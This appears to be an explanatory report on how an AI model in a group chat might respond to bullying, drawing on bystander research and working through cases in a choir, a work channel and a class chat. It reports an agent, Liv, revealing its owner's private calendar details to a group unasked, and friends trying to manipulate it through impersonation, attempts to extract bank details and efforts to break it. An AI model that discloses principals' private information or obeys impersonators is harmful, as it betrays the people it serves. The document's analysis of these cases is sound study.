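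A quarrel can also grow because each reply provokes the next. Ejbye-Ernst (2022), in *Intervention in (inter)action*, describes a fight filmed outside an Amsterdam grocery shop. A customer arrived just after closing time and argued with the security guard. The argument could have ended when the guard went back inside and the customer returned to his scooter, but the guard came out again and pointed at him, and the customer walked over and punched him. Ejbye-Ernst uses this scene to illustrate the interactionist theory of violence, in which the course of a conflict depends partly on what people do during it, not just on who they are or what they wanted at the start. He cites an analysis of violent incidents in which people's actions depended more on what their opponent had just done than on their own earlier behaviour.

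On this account, the assistant's second message may be riskier than its first. If Marcus answers "It's a joke, relax" and goes quiet, he may be backing out of the argument, and explaining further why the clip is hurtful could draw him back in. Repeating the request once makes more sense while he is still mocking Dana than after he has stopped.

### Revenge outside the chat

People who step into street fights risk being hit. Liebst, Philpot and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-National CCTV Footage Shows Low Victimization Risk for Bystander Interveners*, measured that risk in 93 recordings from Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. Of the 337 bystanders who only tried to calm things down, 12 were physically attacked, compared with one of the 602 who stayed out of it. Most of the 12 took a single hit or several shoves, and nobody used a weapon on them.

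Earlier studies that Liebst and colleagues cite found higher rates, partly because they covered different incidents or counted milder reactions as harm.

| Interveners | What counted as harm | Share harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Street conflicts in three cities, calming acts only | Physical attack | 3.6% |
| Assaults in Copenhagen, calming acts only | Physical attack | Just over 10% |
| Assaults in Copenhagen, all interveners | Physical attack | 18% |
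| Young people's arguments involving relatives | Being hurt or threatened | 5.8% |
| Sexual violence | Any negative reaction, including the perpetrator being upset | About 33% |

The Copenhagen recordings came from assaults that somebody had reported to the police, so they probably overstate the risk in ordinary disputes. In those recordings, according to Discover Society's *The Helpful Bystander* (2019), strangers who stepped in were less likely to meet with aggression than people who knew a victim. In the three-city study, the estimated risk was also higher for bystanders who knew somebody in the conflict, at about 5%, compared with 2% for those who didn't. The coders had to guess who knew whom from things like greetings, and they agreed only moderately. If the pattern holds in a chat, the tenor runs more risk than a stranger on Reddit would, though he is more likely to lose a friend than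 to be physically hurt.

The assistant faces no risk itself, which makes it easier for it to act but also removes a reason to be careful. A person who confronts Marcus has to consider how he will react, because he may retaliate against them. An assistant that misjudges him isn't harmed. If he wants to punish someone for the embarrassment, Dana is the most likely target, because he may well assume that she complained.

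Marcus might instead take his anger out on the assistant. In *Conversational Agents to Address Abusive Online Behaviors*, a conference poster, Beauxis-Aussalet suggests that chatbots could keep abusers busy, since they aren't abusing anyone else while they talk to one. She also warns that chatbots might motivate abusers further and make the abuse more frequent and intense. She was proposing research and had no results for either possibility.

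Nobody seems to have measured how often attackers punish a target for what an AI said. The street recordings don't measure this, because they lasted about three minutes on average and the researchers counted harm to bystanders. The American survey recorded whether bullied students said things got worse after they told somebody, but its figures don't separate revenge from other causes.

Even a small chance of revenge can outweigh a visible success. Let q be the chance that a public objection stops the mockery in the chat, and S the harm this spares Dana. Let r be the extra chance that Marcus punishes her later because of the objection, and R the harm that does. The objection helps her on average only if

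q·S > r·R

Suppose an objection has a 50% chance of stopping the mockery (q), which would spare Dana 4 units of harm (S), while retaliation would cause her 20 (R). These numbers are invented, but they reflect the possibility that weeks of cold treatment at rehearsals hurt more than one evening's mockery. The expected benefit, qS, is then 2, so the objection does more harm than good once the chance of retaliation (r) exceeds 10%. At 15%, Dana is worse off by 1 unit on average, but the chat would show the mockery stopping half the time and none of the retaliation. If the developer tuned the assistant on what happens in the chat, it would learn to object more.

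The signs in the chat are faint. Dana may stop posting, leave the group, or suddenly insist that the whole thing was funny, but any of these could have an innocent explanation. The assistant would learn more by asking her privately a few days later ("Has Marcus said anything to you about this outside the chat?"), if she trusts it enough to answer.

### When the choir turns on Marcus

Other members may add their own objections after the assistant's. Each may be fair, but together they can make Marcus look like the one under attack. The Association for Psychological Science's *When Moral Outrage Goes Viral, It Can Come Across as Bullying* describes six experiments on this, with a total of 3,377 participants. Takuya Sawaoka and Benoît Monin of Stanford University published the experiments in 2018.

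Pacific Standard's *Moral Outrage Can Backfire When It Goes Viral* describes two of the experiments. In the first, 397 adults saw a real post by a white woman who had put black tape on her face and joked about fitting in at her historically black college. They read either two or ten critical replies, which the researchers had written, and then rated the person who posted the first or last reply. They thought worse of that critic when there were ten replies, even if it was the first critic, who couldn't have known that others would join in.

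In the second experiment, 602 adults saw a photograph of a woman making an obscene gesture at Arlington National Cemetery, next to a posted request for silence and respect. With it they saw either two critical replies, ten critical replies, or a single critical reply upvoted by one or nine other people. Participants again thought worse of a critic whom many others had backed, and they judged the woman less harshly when ten people criticised her than when two did. In the last experiment, observers thought less of a critic as the number of critics grew, but people who imagined themselves as one of the critics still thought well of their own comment.

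The offender's identity made little difference to how participants judged the critics. Participants had less sympathy for a man with ties to a white supremacist organisation, but they still viewed each critic more negatively when many people criticised him. Sawaoka and Monin had preregistered two of the studies, committing to those analyses before seeing the results.

They later ran seven more studies with 3,406 people. According to the British Psychological Society, when more people criticized an offender, participants again felt more sympathy for him and saw the outrage as excessive, but they also saw condemnation as more normal. Sympathy reduced their condemnation of the offender, while their own growing outrage increased it. Sawaoka suggests in *Can Online Viral Outrage Change Hearts and Minds* that collective outrage may be less persuasive because it is so common. The later studies support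 the finding about sympathy, but they aren't an independent replication because the same two researchers ran them. They also show that people can feel sorry for an offender and still think he did something wrong.

The choir has seven members besides Dana and Marcus, so a pile-on there could be nearly as large as the one in the experiments. It isn't clear how many critics, between two and ten, it takes for the sympathy to set in. The upvotes are a particular problem, because thumbs-up reactions under the assistant's message would show Dana that people are on her side but might also make Marcus look outnumbered. However, participants in the experiments were judging strangers, and most of the posts offended a whole group of people. Dana is one person, and everybody in the choir knows her, so they may keep more of their sympathy for her.

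The wording of objections also affects onlookers. *Standing up to problematic content on social media*, by Zhao, Bazarova and colleagues, compared seven kinds of objection on a simulated site: appealing to the offender's conscience, appealing to logic, attacking the offender's reputation, threatening violence, telling the offender to leave, announcing one's own departure, and saying that the content was unacceptable. Onlookers approved most of appeals to conscience and were most inclined to downvote threats and attacks on reputation. They preferred gentler objections even when the offence was severe. Participants were only stating how they would respond to strangers, but the results suggest that Dana could lose some support if another member calls Marcus a pathetic bully. Rong and colleagues, who saw such replies in the QQ groups, warn that defenders who go too far can become bullies themselves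 and start another round of bullying.

The shift is visible when people stop discussing the clip and start discussing its critics. Somebody writes "OK, he gets it", or Marcus's complaint about being ganged up on gets more hearts than Dana's recording did. The assistant could try to prevent this by directing members towards Dana: "If you enjoyed Dana's solo, she'd probably like to hear it." Even a dozen kind messages to her wouldn't increase the number of people criticising Marcus. Telling everybody the matter is closed would also limit the pile-on, but it would give the silent members permission to stay silent.

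### A false accusation, or an unwanted defence

All this assumes that the assistant was right. An assistant whose detector flags mostly harmless messages will eventually accuse someone who has done nothing wrong. Perhaps Dana sent Marcus the clip herself because she thought it was funny. If so, he now has to defend himself to the whole choir, and she has to explain a joke she was enjoying.

The Cornell study of moderators found that people doubt an AI's decisions more than other moderators' when the harassment is ambiguous, so such cases are difficult even when the assistant is right. Nearly 400 people took part, using what they thought was a new social network for pictures of food. In the ambiguous cases, they were also less sure that an AI moderator served all users' interests, according to Newswise.

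This extra doubt may be reasonable, since an AI's judgment is most likely to be wrong in ambiguous cases. When an assistant objects to a clip that could pass for a joke, it humiliates Marcus if it is wrong, and even if it is right, many members may not believe it, which he can take as proof that he did nothing wrong. The participants were onlookers, and the users they saw quarrelling were bots. Someone accused by an AI in front of his friends would presumably judge it more harshly than they did.

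Dana may say that Marcus had her permission. The assistant should then withdraw its accusation in the group chat, since a private apology would leave the accusation standing for everyone else. Dana might be saying this just to end the confrontation, but the assistant can ask her about that privately later without keeping Marcus under suspicion in the group.

Dana may not want help even if Marcus meant to hurt her. After the assistant objects publicly, the members discuss whether she is upset, whether she should be, and what should happen to Marcus. She may have planned to ignore the clip and sing well on Thursday, but now she has to manage eight people's concern. Beauxis-Aussalet asks whether it is acceptable for a chatbot to intervene without the victim's consent, and leaves the question open. It may be acceptable when someone threatens violence. When someone posts a mocking clip, asking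 Dana first takes a few minutes, and if she doesn't answer, the assistant can still help in less public ways.

An assistant that also talks to members privately can take even more control away from Dana. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* describes Liv, an AI agent with access to its owner's calendar. When a friend suggested lunch, Liv told the whole group that its owner had only a family call that Friday. Liv was trying to be useful, and nobody had told it to keep the call private. An assistant trying to help Dana might similarly tell the group that she has been anxious about her voice for years, which would be true and relevant but probably worse for her than the clip.

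She may show that she doesn't want the attention by playing the matter down, changing the subject, or deleting her original recording. If she does, the assistant should drop the subject in the group, no matter how good its case against Marcus is.

### Baiting the assistant and leaving it behind

Liv is also the best-documented example of how friends treat an AI that joins their group. Leonardo Borges, an engineer, built it on Anthropic's Claude in early 2026, gave it a name, a picture and a phone number, and added it to nine of his WhatsApp and Signal group chats, which had roughly 15 to 20 members in total. For about two months, Liv booked lunches, answered questions and joined in without being asked.

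Within minutes of meeting Liv, one friend made a sexual demand, then tried to get Borges's bank details, and ended up praising Liv. Others tried to get gossip out of it or commit Borges to an expensive restaurant bill. One pretended to be Borges to give it orders, but Liv spotted this from the data attached to the messages. Some friends set up a separate group to break it.

Borges built Liv, studied his own experience, and coded the messages alone, and he now sells a similar agent by subscription. The people testing Liv were his friends, and many were interested in technology. So *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* can show that such things happen but not how common they are. Liv also wasn't meant to stop people from being unkind. An assistant with that job would give people more to play with, because they could make it scold someone on demand.

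If the choir discovers that the assistant objects to insults, two members might trade fake ones to set it off. This is fairly harmless until someone makes Dana the target. Marcus can then post another clip of her "to see what the bot does", and she has to put up with mockery he can call an experiment. The fake insults also make it easier to dismiss a real one. The assistant might recognize the baiting if insults come in bursts, people mention it by name beforehand, or they laugh more at its reply than at the insult. It can then stop responding in public while still paying attention to what happens to Dana.

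The members can also exclude the assistant by starting a second chat, which takes a minute. The new chat may include everybody except the assistant and Dana. She would then lose both its help and her place in the conversation. In the old chat this could look like success, since the insults stop. The assistant would have to notice that ordinary talk has dropped too, or that people refer to jokes it has never seen. If insults fall from ten a month to two while total messages fall from 1,000 to 200, the rate of insults per message hasn't changed.

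### Whether an AI has any business rebuking a member

Even if the assistant is right about the clip and says so politely, Marcus can still question its standing to comment. People often reject even accurate criticism from someone who is outside their group or can't be held to the same rules. The assistant doesn't sing, has never been embarrassed at a rehearsal, and can't lose a friend over what it says.

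If the clip is cruel, Marcus has a good reason to delete it, whether the conductor or a calendar tool points that out. This doesn't settle whether the assistant should be the one to ask. A stranger at the next table may be right about how a couple treat each other, but we would still expect the stranger to have a good reason for speaking up.

Liv's groups show that an AI can gain some standing of this kind. One friend insisted that Liv was "one of us". Another agreed, while calling it "still a bot", and expected the group to notice if it disappeared. When somebody called Meta AI into a chat that included Liv, a member told it, "you're excused, please leave." This happened only once, but it suggests that members decide an AI's standing and that a general-purpose assistant starts with little of it.

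Friends of Liv's owner also couldn't tell whether a message came from an instruction he had just given, a standing instruction, or Liv's own initiative. That uncertainty would matter more if the message were a rebuke. If the tenor had added the choir's assistant to the chat, Marcus might think the objection was really the tenor's, sent through a machine so that the tenor could deny it. If Dana had added it, Marcus would have even more reason to blame her. The assistant could say that nobody had asked it to write, if that was true, but Marcus might not believe it.

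Borges and his co-author also argue that agreeing to have an AI in a chat is different from agreeing to what it does with the messages. The same distinction applies to authority. The choir members accepted an assistant to track rehearsal dates, not to judge their conduct. They could give it that role, much as players accept a referee who isn't on either team. The assistant could then remind Marcus of a rule he had accepted, such as not posting clips of other members without asking. Without that agreement, it has better grounds for speaking to Dana, who can decline its help, than for rebuking Marcus.

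### What silence costs

None of this shows that interventions usually backfire. The large Reddit trial found no clear backlash from people who received a bot's reply. In *Does Third-Party Intervention Matter?*, Ejbye-Ernst (2023) found that third-party intervention made people stop fighting or quarrelling on the streets of Amsterdam, and Discover Society concludes from research on street conflicts that intervention helps victims. However, the Amsterdam effect came from physical force. Expressing disapproval, which is all an assistant in a chat can do, made no noticeable difference in either direction.

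The Reddit result is reassuring mainly about the first danger, that an attacker will respond with more abuse. The researchers counted insults posted publicly on Reddit, so they couldn't have detected a cruel private message to the target, a move to a second chat, or a target's wish that nobody had said anything.

Doing nothing can also do harm. Rong and colleagues cite researchers who think that both the attacker and the target may take inaction for approval, which makes matters worse. Others consider inaction helpful if it stops the harmful material from spreading. Both can be true of the choir. A member who doesn't forward the clip keeps its audience smaller, but Dana can't see that decision, only that he hasn't written to her.

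An assistant's silence can also hurt once people treat it as a member of the group. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* reports that a woman in one of Liv's chats was hurt when she posted a photograph of her baby son and Liv didn't react. She asked Liv why it hadn't. If the choir's assistant usually congratulates people on their recordings, Dana may notice that it doesn't comment on hers while people are sharing the clip.

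Silence also becomes more misleading after the assistant has objected to something. In the meetings with Jarvis, the session leader planted 84 errors. Jarvis responded to 52, participants corrected ten before it did, and 22 went uncorrected. Oh and colleagues warn that a statement isn't right just because Jarvis let it pass. If the choir's assistant objects to one cruel joke and says nothing about the next, members may think the second joke is acceptable. The assistant may instead have failed to understand it or judged a public reply too risky. It can tell Dana privately that its silence in the group doesn't mean approval, but the other eight members, including Marcus, won't see that message.

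## Choosing a response and testing whether it helped

Speaking and staying silent can both hurt Dana, so the assistant's designers must decide beforehand what it should check and in what order. Nobody seems to have tested a complete procedure for this. A workable one has seven steps. Some are supported by research, mostly from schools, streets and public platforms, and others are based only on judgment.

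1. Is anyone in danger? If a message contains a credible threat, blackmail or a sign that somebody may harm themselves, the assistant should alert a person who can protect the target before it does anything else. This step rests on judgment alone.

2. How sure is the assistant? The probability of an attack has to exceed the threshold for the response it is considering. The finding behind this step is that where attacks are rare, most alarms are false, as they would be with the classifier that Hemphill and colleagues built.

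3. Has a member already acted? Oh and colleagues argue that before an agent speaks, it needs evidence that the group hasn't already corrected the mistake. With attacks there is a further reason to check, because onlookers feel more sympathy for an offender when many people criticise him. How long to wait for a member to act is a matter of judgment.

4. What does the target want? The assistant should ask privately. The Youth Voice students' experience of telling bullies to stop suggests that a target may have good reason not to want a confrontation.

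5. Who has authority here? The assistant needs to know who can remove a message or a member, and whether that person is involved in the attack. For the same students, telling an adult at school backfired more often than telling a friend, so the person with the most power isn't always the best one to tell. Going around an administrator who is the attacker rests on judgment alone.

6. Which is the least intrusive tactic likely to work? Support for the target usually comes first, then help from a friend, a private request to the attacker, a report to an administrator, and finally a public objection. Targets' own accounts favour support over confrontation. The rest of the order is judgment, because researchers haven't compared these tactics in private chats. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, OpenAI tells them to prefer actions that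 disrupt people little and are easy to reverse. A public accusation does badly on both counts, since nobody can unread it.

7. When should it stop? It should stop when the target asks, when the attack has ended and the target needs nothing more, or when a person has taken over. The bots in the Reddit trial never posted twice in the same thread, and research on street conflicts suggests that each reply can provoke the next. A limit of one request and one repetition is a judgment.

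Current models have trouble waiting for members to act. In *When Should AI Chime In?* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), 89 people held 35 typed group conversations about research topics or plans for trips and events. They then wrote 384 factual messages that an AI could usefully have added, and marked when they would have wanted each one. The researchers showed the conversations to 15 models one turn at a time, and the models decided at each turn whether to post the message. The models posted too early for every participant in 46% of cases and too late for every participant in 1%. People who hadn't taken part in the conversations were too early in 40% of cases.

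The models' explanations for speaking nearly always focused on the message's relevance. About one explanation in 700 compared speaking now with waiting for a later moment. A fact about hotel prices does little harm if it comes early, but an objection to Marcus's clip could preempt one the tenor was about to post. A private question to Dana doesn't have to wait, because it doesn't replace anything another member might say. Waiting ten minutes before a public message might be reasonable in a chat where people usually answer quickly, though that figure is a guess.

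### An insult among twelve friends

Twelve friends are planning a week in a rented cottage, and an assistant keeps track of who has paid for what. Priya writes that she'll skip the boat trip to save money. Tom replies, "Every group needs a freeloader." Five minutes later, Nadia writes, "That's unfair, Tom. She paid for all the petrol."

Nobody is in danger. Taken literally, Tom's remark is an insult, but these friends tease each other constantly and Priya hasn't reacted. Suppose the assistant puts the chance of a real attack at 40%. Under the invented values used earlier, this justifies a private message but not a public one. Nadia has already objected, and did it better than the assistant could have, because she is Priya's friend and had a fact ready. The group is made up of equals, so it has no administrator worth involving.

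The right choice is to say nothing in the group. A second objection would make Tom look outnumbered, and it would come from the software that does the accounts. The assistant writes only to Priya:

"Tom's remark about freeloading seemed unkind to me, though you know him better than I do. I'll leave it alone unless you'd like me to do something about it."

If Priya answers that Tom is always like this, or doesn't answer, the assistant does nothing more. It could reasonably have skipped even this message, since Nadia may be writing to Priya at the same time. If Nadia had said nothing, the assistant could have offered to ask a friend of Priya's choice to talk to Tom.

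### A manager in a 30-person work channel

Amira works in a team of 30 whose channel includes an AI assistant that compiles weekly reports. Her manager, Victor, posts her spreadsheet with the comment "Can someone who can count check this?" It is his fourth such remark in three weeks, and all four were about her.

There is no physical danger, and the assistant can be fairly sure that this is an attack. The remarks are repeated and come from someone with power over the target, two common signs of bullying. The other 28 people have said nothing, but Victor is their manager too, so their silence is very weak evidence that they find his comments acceptable. The assistant can't report the matter to the person with the most authority in the channel, because that is Victor. Human resources might help Amira or might protect the company, and she can judge better than the assistant which is more likely.

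The assistant has one advantage here, because checking figures is part of its job. It compares her totals with the invoices, finds that they match, and writes to her privately:

"Your totals match the invoices. Would you like me to say so in the channel? I can also list the dates and wording of the comments about your work. The company may be able to read this conversation, so you may prefer to discuss the comments with someone outside the company first."

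If she agrees, the assistant posts, "I checked Amira's totals against the invoices and they match." This contradicts Victor's insinuation in front of the other 28 people without accusing him of anything. If the totals had been wrong, the assistant would have told Amira privately and posted nothing.

Amira may want to answer Victor herself. Lu and colleagues use the term "synthetic buffering" for letting an AI draft the reply to a harasser, so that it takes on part of the emotional work. A draft could help, but she would still have to face Victor after sending it. The assistant shouldn't write to Victor unless she asks, because he would probably assume she had complained.

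After Victor's next remark, the assistant can ask Amira once whether she wants anything different, and then leave the offer open. Victor may keep making such remarks for months while the assistant compiles his reports. Stopping there respects Amira's wishes but doesn't protect her. An employer that wants the assistant to do more has to give it someone above Victor to tell.

### A photo in a class chat of 28 pupils

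A school has added a homework assistant to a class chat of 28 pupils aged 14. At 4:12 one afternoon, a boy posts a private photo of his classmate Leila and writes that he'll post the rest tomorrow unless she does what he told her.

This case ends the usual order at the first step. The photo might turn out to be an unflattering picture from a school trip and the threat a joke, but a false alarm would cost little compared with a missed case. If a justified alert is worth 50 and a mistaken one costs 2 (invented values again), the threshold is 2/52, or just under 4%. The assistant writes at once to the member of staff whom the school named for such cases when it set up the chat:

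"A pupil posted a private photo of Leila in the class chat at 4:12 and threatened to post more. I haven't copied it. Please have it removed and speak to Leila today, before anyone speaks to the class."

If the assistant can hide the post, it should. It keeps the time, the sender's name and the words of the threat, but not the photo, since another copy is the last thing Leila needs and saving one may be a crime if the image is sexual. It tells her what it has done without waiting for her permission:

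"I've told Ms Okafor about the photo and the threat, because this is too serious to leave until tomorrow. You're not in trouble with me or with her. You don't have to answer him. Is there another adult you'd like with you?"

The assistant should check with Ms Okafor before promising anything on her behalf, but an adult who has agreed to take such reports can approve that sentence in advance. A public message is harder to justify because it draws attention to the photo, but 26 other pupils may have seen it and could forward it within seconds. One short post seems worth the risk: "Don't save or forward the photo. The school knows about it." The post doesn't name Leila or describe the picture. If Ms Okafor hasn't replied within a few minutes, the assistant contacts the next person on the school's list. Once an adult has taken charge, the assistant stops giving advice and goes back to helping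 with homework only when that adult says so.

OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec in December 2025. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, models should favour prevention and early intervention when credible risks arise, and encourage teenagers to involve parents, guardians and other trusted adults. Encouraging a teenager to tell an adult is a weaker intervention than telling the adult directly. A school that wants the assistant to alert adults itself should decide this beforehand and tell the pupils, who may otherwise believe that the chat is private.

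### Guest or participant

The assistant wrote to Priya and Amira though they hadn't asked it for anything. On one view, it shouldn't have, because an assistant in somebody else's chat is a guest and should speak only when asked or when the harm is serious. On the other view, an assistant that sees abuse and carries on with its task is a participant that helps make the abuse seem normal.

OpenAI comes closest to the guest position. Its 2025 Model Spec forbids its models from pursuing goals that nobody has given them, including "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality". The document also describes a case very similar to the choir's, in which a user is having difficulties with a peer. The assistant may advise the user but must never message the peer on its own initiative. Developers and users can't override these rules. OpenAI last updated the document in August 2026, and its summary of the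 changes doesn't mention these rules. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT enters the group chat globally*, the assistant in ChatGPT's former group chats would not join two people arguing about where to have dinner unless somebody brought it in.

The best argument for this restraint is that the choir consented only to a rehearsal planner. The number of chats also matters, because a company whose assistant corrects people's manners in millions of private chats is applying its own standard of good manners to all of them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* objects more generally to concentrating control of AI in the hands of a few. Restraint may also keep people thinking for themselves, since research cited in *Can You Say This for Me?* found that a socially prominent agent can suppress people's critical thinking.

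The participant position starts from the fact that silence isn't neutral. If the assistant posts "Rehearsal is at seven on Thursday" right after Marcus's clip, it has behaved exactly as it would have after a harmless message, and Dana can see that. Nobody seems to have published this exact argument, but parts of it appear in several places. Hemphill and colleagues, who tried to automate every step of the five-step model, cite research in which inactive bystanders made bullying more harmful to the target.

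People may also expect more of an AI once it behaves like a member. *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026) reports that pairs of people rarely ignored an AI agent completely when it had a seat at the table, and often invited it to speak once they had finished their thought. One participant in *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts* (2025) complained that an AI was enthusiastic when addressed but "otherwise disengaged". Neither study involved abuse, so they suggest only that people who are polite to an agent could take its silence personally, as the mother in Liv's chat did.

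*LoSoNA* (2026), which tests whether models adapt to a group's customs, includes an example that is at best weak support for the participant position. In a scripted chat among friends training for endurance events, members defend anyone whom another member attacks. When one of them mocks Chloe for slowing the group down, the model Qwen2.5-72B tells him that's enough and that they are there to support each other. The evaluation counted this as the right response, but the model was following a custom that the members had already shown it, and its reply repeats much of what one of them had written earlier. In the choir, the only visible reactions to the clip are two laughing emojis, so an assistant that simply adapted to local customs there might learn to laugh.

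The two positions conflict most over a public rebuke. The guest position is stronger there, but it gives less reason for ignoring Dana. OpenAI tells its models to notify the user and ask for approval when a task would benefit from going beyond the agreed scope. Privately asking Dana whether she wants help is close to that, but sending Marcus an unrequested message is not, and the rule about peers appears to forbid it. The choir could settle the matter by asking the assistant to look out for mockery.

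That solution is harder to apply in a group because, under OpenAI's 2025 rules, a later instruction replaces an earlier one of the same rank. Applied mechanically, this would let Marcus cancel Dana's request for help by telling the assistant to ignore her. OpenAI tells models to follow the intent of instructions as well as their wording, which should prevent this. Still, a developer of group assistants would do better to write a separate rule for this case.

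Much of the remaining disagreement depends on whether people take an assistant's silence as approval. Researchers could show people the same attack followed by a routine post from the assistant, an objection from it, or no post, and ask what they think the group considers acceptable. Until someone tests this, an assistant can at least delay routine posts for an hour after an apparent attack.

### What to measure

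Counting the attacker's later messages, as most trials on public platforms have done, leaves out the target. A trial in group chats should measure at least these outcomes:

| Outcome | How to measure it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Target's wellbeing | Private questions after three days and again after four weeks | The targets who are worst off may not answer |
| Repeat attacks | Messages in the chat, plus the target's reports of attacks elsewhere | Attacks may move to a chat that researchers can't see |
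| Members' own interventions | Objections and kind messages in the chat, plus questions about private ones | Members may report more help than they gave |
| Departures | Members who leave, go quiet or start another chat | People also leave for unrelated reasons |
| Attacker's next messages | Insults as a number and as a share of messages | Behaviour often improves after a bad spell without any intervention |

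The wellbeing questions should cover whether things got better or worse, as the Youth Voice survey did, and whether the target would want the same response again. Every member should get the same questionnaire, because if only Dana received one, anyone who saw it on her phone would learn that the researchers considered her a target. The people who code the messages shouldn't know which chats had an active assistant, so researchers should remove its posts from the transcripts first.

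The table should include members' interventions because an assistant can displace them. According to Qin and colleagues, research on AI and cyberbullying has concentrated on automated methods rather than on strengthening bystanders. If an assistant's kind message to Dana kept three friends from sending their own, a trial that ignored what members do would miss that effect.

A response can seem to protect targets only because some of them left the chat. Suppose 20 of 100 targets are attacked again when the assistant does nothing, and 15 of 100 when it objects publicly. If ten targets in the second group left because they were embarrassed, and five of them would have been attacked again had they stayed, their leaving explains the whole difference.

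### Why a trial needs about 900 chats per group

Even a useful assistant would probably have a modest effect, and modest effects take large trials to detect. Let p₁ be the share of chats with a repeat attack when the assistant doesn't respond, and p₂ the share when it does. The number of chats needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference when none exists to 5%. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, which means that it would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. For a fall from 20% to 15%, the formula gives

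n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1275) / 0.0025 ≈ 902

| Repeat attacks fall from 20% to | Chats needed per group |
|---|---|
| 10% | About 200 |
| 15% | About 900 |
| 18% | About 6,000 |

The trial of the virtual co-host for video meetings had 12 groups, and Wang and colleagues collected 35 conversations for their study of timing. Studies this small can show how people react to an assistant, but they could miss the effect even if the assistant halved repeat attacks.

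The 900 chats per group also include only those in which a first attack occurs. If one chat in five has an attack during the trial, researchers need to recruit about 4,500 chats per group. Comparing five tactics with no response would take six groups, or 27,000 chats, before allowing for people who drop out. A first trial should therefore test only one or two responses, such as a private message to the target, alone or combined with a request to the attacker.

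### Why whole chats have to be randomised

Hemphill and colleagues randomly assigned individual Reddit users, which makes sense on a site where most of them never meet. In the choir, the same design would have the assistant respond to Marcus's attacks but ignore the tenor's. The tenor, although in the control group, would see the reply to Marcus and might behave better. A private message can also spread, because Marcus may complain about it to other members.

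This leakage makes an effective assistant look weaker. Suppose the assistant lowers the rate from 20% to 15%, but members of the control group get half the benefit. Their rate drops to 17.5%, and detecting the remaining difference of 2.5 percentage points would take about 3,400 cases per group instead of 900. Researchers should assign every member of a chat to the same condition, as the Kentucky trial did with schools. If several singers are also in a quiz team's chat, both chats should be in the same condition.

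Answers from members of one chat resemble each other, since they have all seen the same quarrels. Treating them as independent exaggerates how much the researchers know. With m people answering per chat and a correlation of ρ between their answers, the number of people needed rises by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

For chats of twelve people, with a correlation of 0.05 between members' answers, the required sample grows by a factor of 1.55. A survey that would need 900 unrelated people therefore needs about 1,400 members, or 117 chats. This applies to questions that every member answers, such as whether they feel safe posting. Whether a target is attacked again is a single result for the whole chat, so measuring that still takes about 900 chats.

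Researchers also have to decide what the control chats get. The fairest test of the response itself compares it with an assistant that detects attacks but stays silent. Testing whether the assistant's presence makes members less helpful requires another group of chats with no assistant. Nothing detects attacks in those chats, so researchers would have to use the same method to find attacks in donated transcripts from every group. If the assistant's presence also deters first attacks, comparing only the chats that had an attack would be misleading, because the remaining attackers may be the most determined. The main comparison between chats with and without an assistant should then include every chat.

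### What simulated members can't show

A developer could use language models to simulate thousands of choirs in an afternoon and look for blunders. The simulations can show whether the assistant reports Marcus to Marcus himself, posts Dana's private reply in the group, or keeps arguing after someone has told it to stop. A model that fails with simulated members shouldn't be used with real ones.

Success with simulated members is much weaker evidence. Wang and colleagues, who studied timing, cite evidence that synthetic group conversations don't resemble human ones. They also point out that a transcript records what people said but not when they would have welcomed a message that nobody sent. They could learn that only by asking the participants. A simulated Dana can say she feels supported, but she has no rehearsal on Thursday and no history with the tenor. A simulated Marcus may apologise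 because models tend to be agreeable, and he can't retaliate outside the chat unless the researcher includes other settings in the simulation.

Replaying real conversations avoids invented dialogue, but testing an assistant on complete transcripts gives it information it wouldn't have in a live chat, such as whether Nadia is about to object. In the timing study, 58% of the models' choices matched a participant's ideal moment when they were given the whole conversation, compared with only 19% when they had to choose as it unfolded. Replays also can't show how the conversation would have continued after the assistant's message, because the people in them never saw it.

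### The ethics of staging an attack

Researchers could get results faster by staging attacks instead of waiting for them. Darley and Latané staged the seizure, and Rong and colleagues used scripts on QQ. In a private chat, unlike on QQ, researchers would have to use real members, and the others would see Marcus mock Dana without knowing that both had agreed to it. Someone who laughed would later learn that researchers had watched him laugh at a friend. Explaining the experiment afterwards would end the deception, but members would still remember who stayed silent.

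Staging an attack on someone who hasn't agreed to it is hard to defend. A milder alternative is to recruit strangers who consent to a discussion that may become unpleasant, with actors playing both the attacker and the target. Participants can leave at any time, and researchers can watch for distress. But strangers lack the friendships that distinguish a private chat, so such an experiment can test the wording of a message better than its consequences.

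Researchers could also adapt the method used in the timing study. They could ask members of a real chat for permission to use an old quarrel, then show each of them several messages an assistant might have sent and ask which they would have wanted, and when. In the original study, participants then saw each other's answers and could revise their own. Researchers should leave out that step, since it would show Marcus what Dana had wanted. Participants would still be guessing how they would have felt, but the target would be judging her own case.

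A trial that waits for real attacks has ethical problems too. Every member, including any future attacker, has to consent to the assistant reading the chat, and groups that agree to this are probably friendlier than most. In the control chats, the researchers' software will detect attacks and do nothing. Doing nothing is acceptable only for milder attacks, and only while nobody knows whether responding helps. Threats like the one against Leila need the same immediate response in every chat. An independent committee should be able to stop the trial if targets in the chats with an active assistant report that things are getting worse, even if insults become less frequent.

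Before automating their bots, Hemphill and colleagues had a team member post replies by hand and spend hours each day reading how people reacted, partly to make sure the replies caused no immediate and obvious harm. A trial in private chats could start similarly, with a few dozen groups that agree to let a person approve each message before the assistant sends it. The members should know who this person is, because the job would involve reading a lot of their private conversation.
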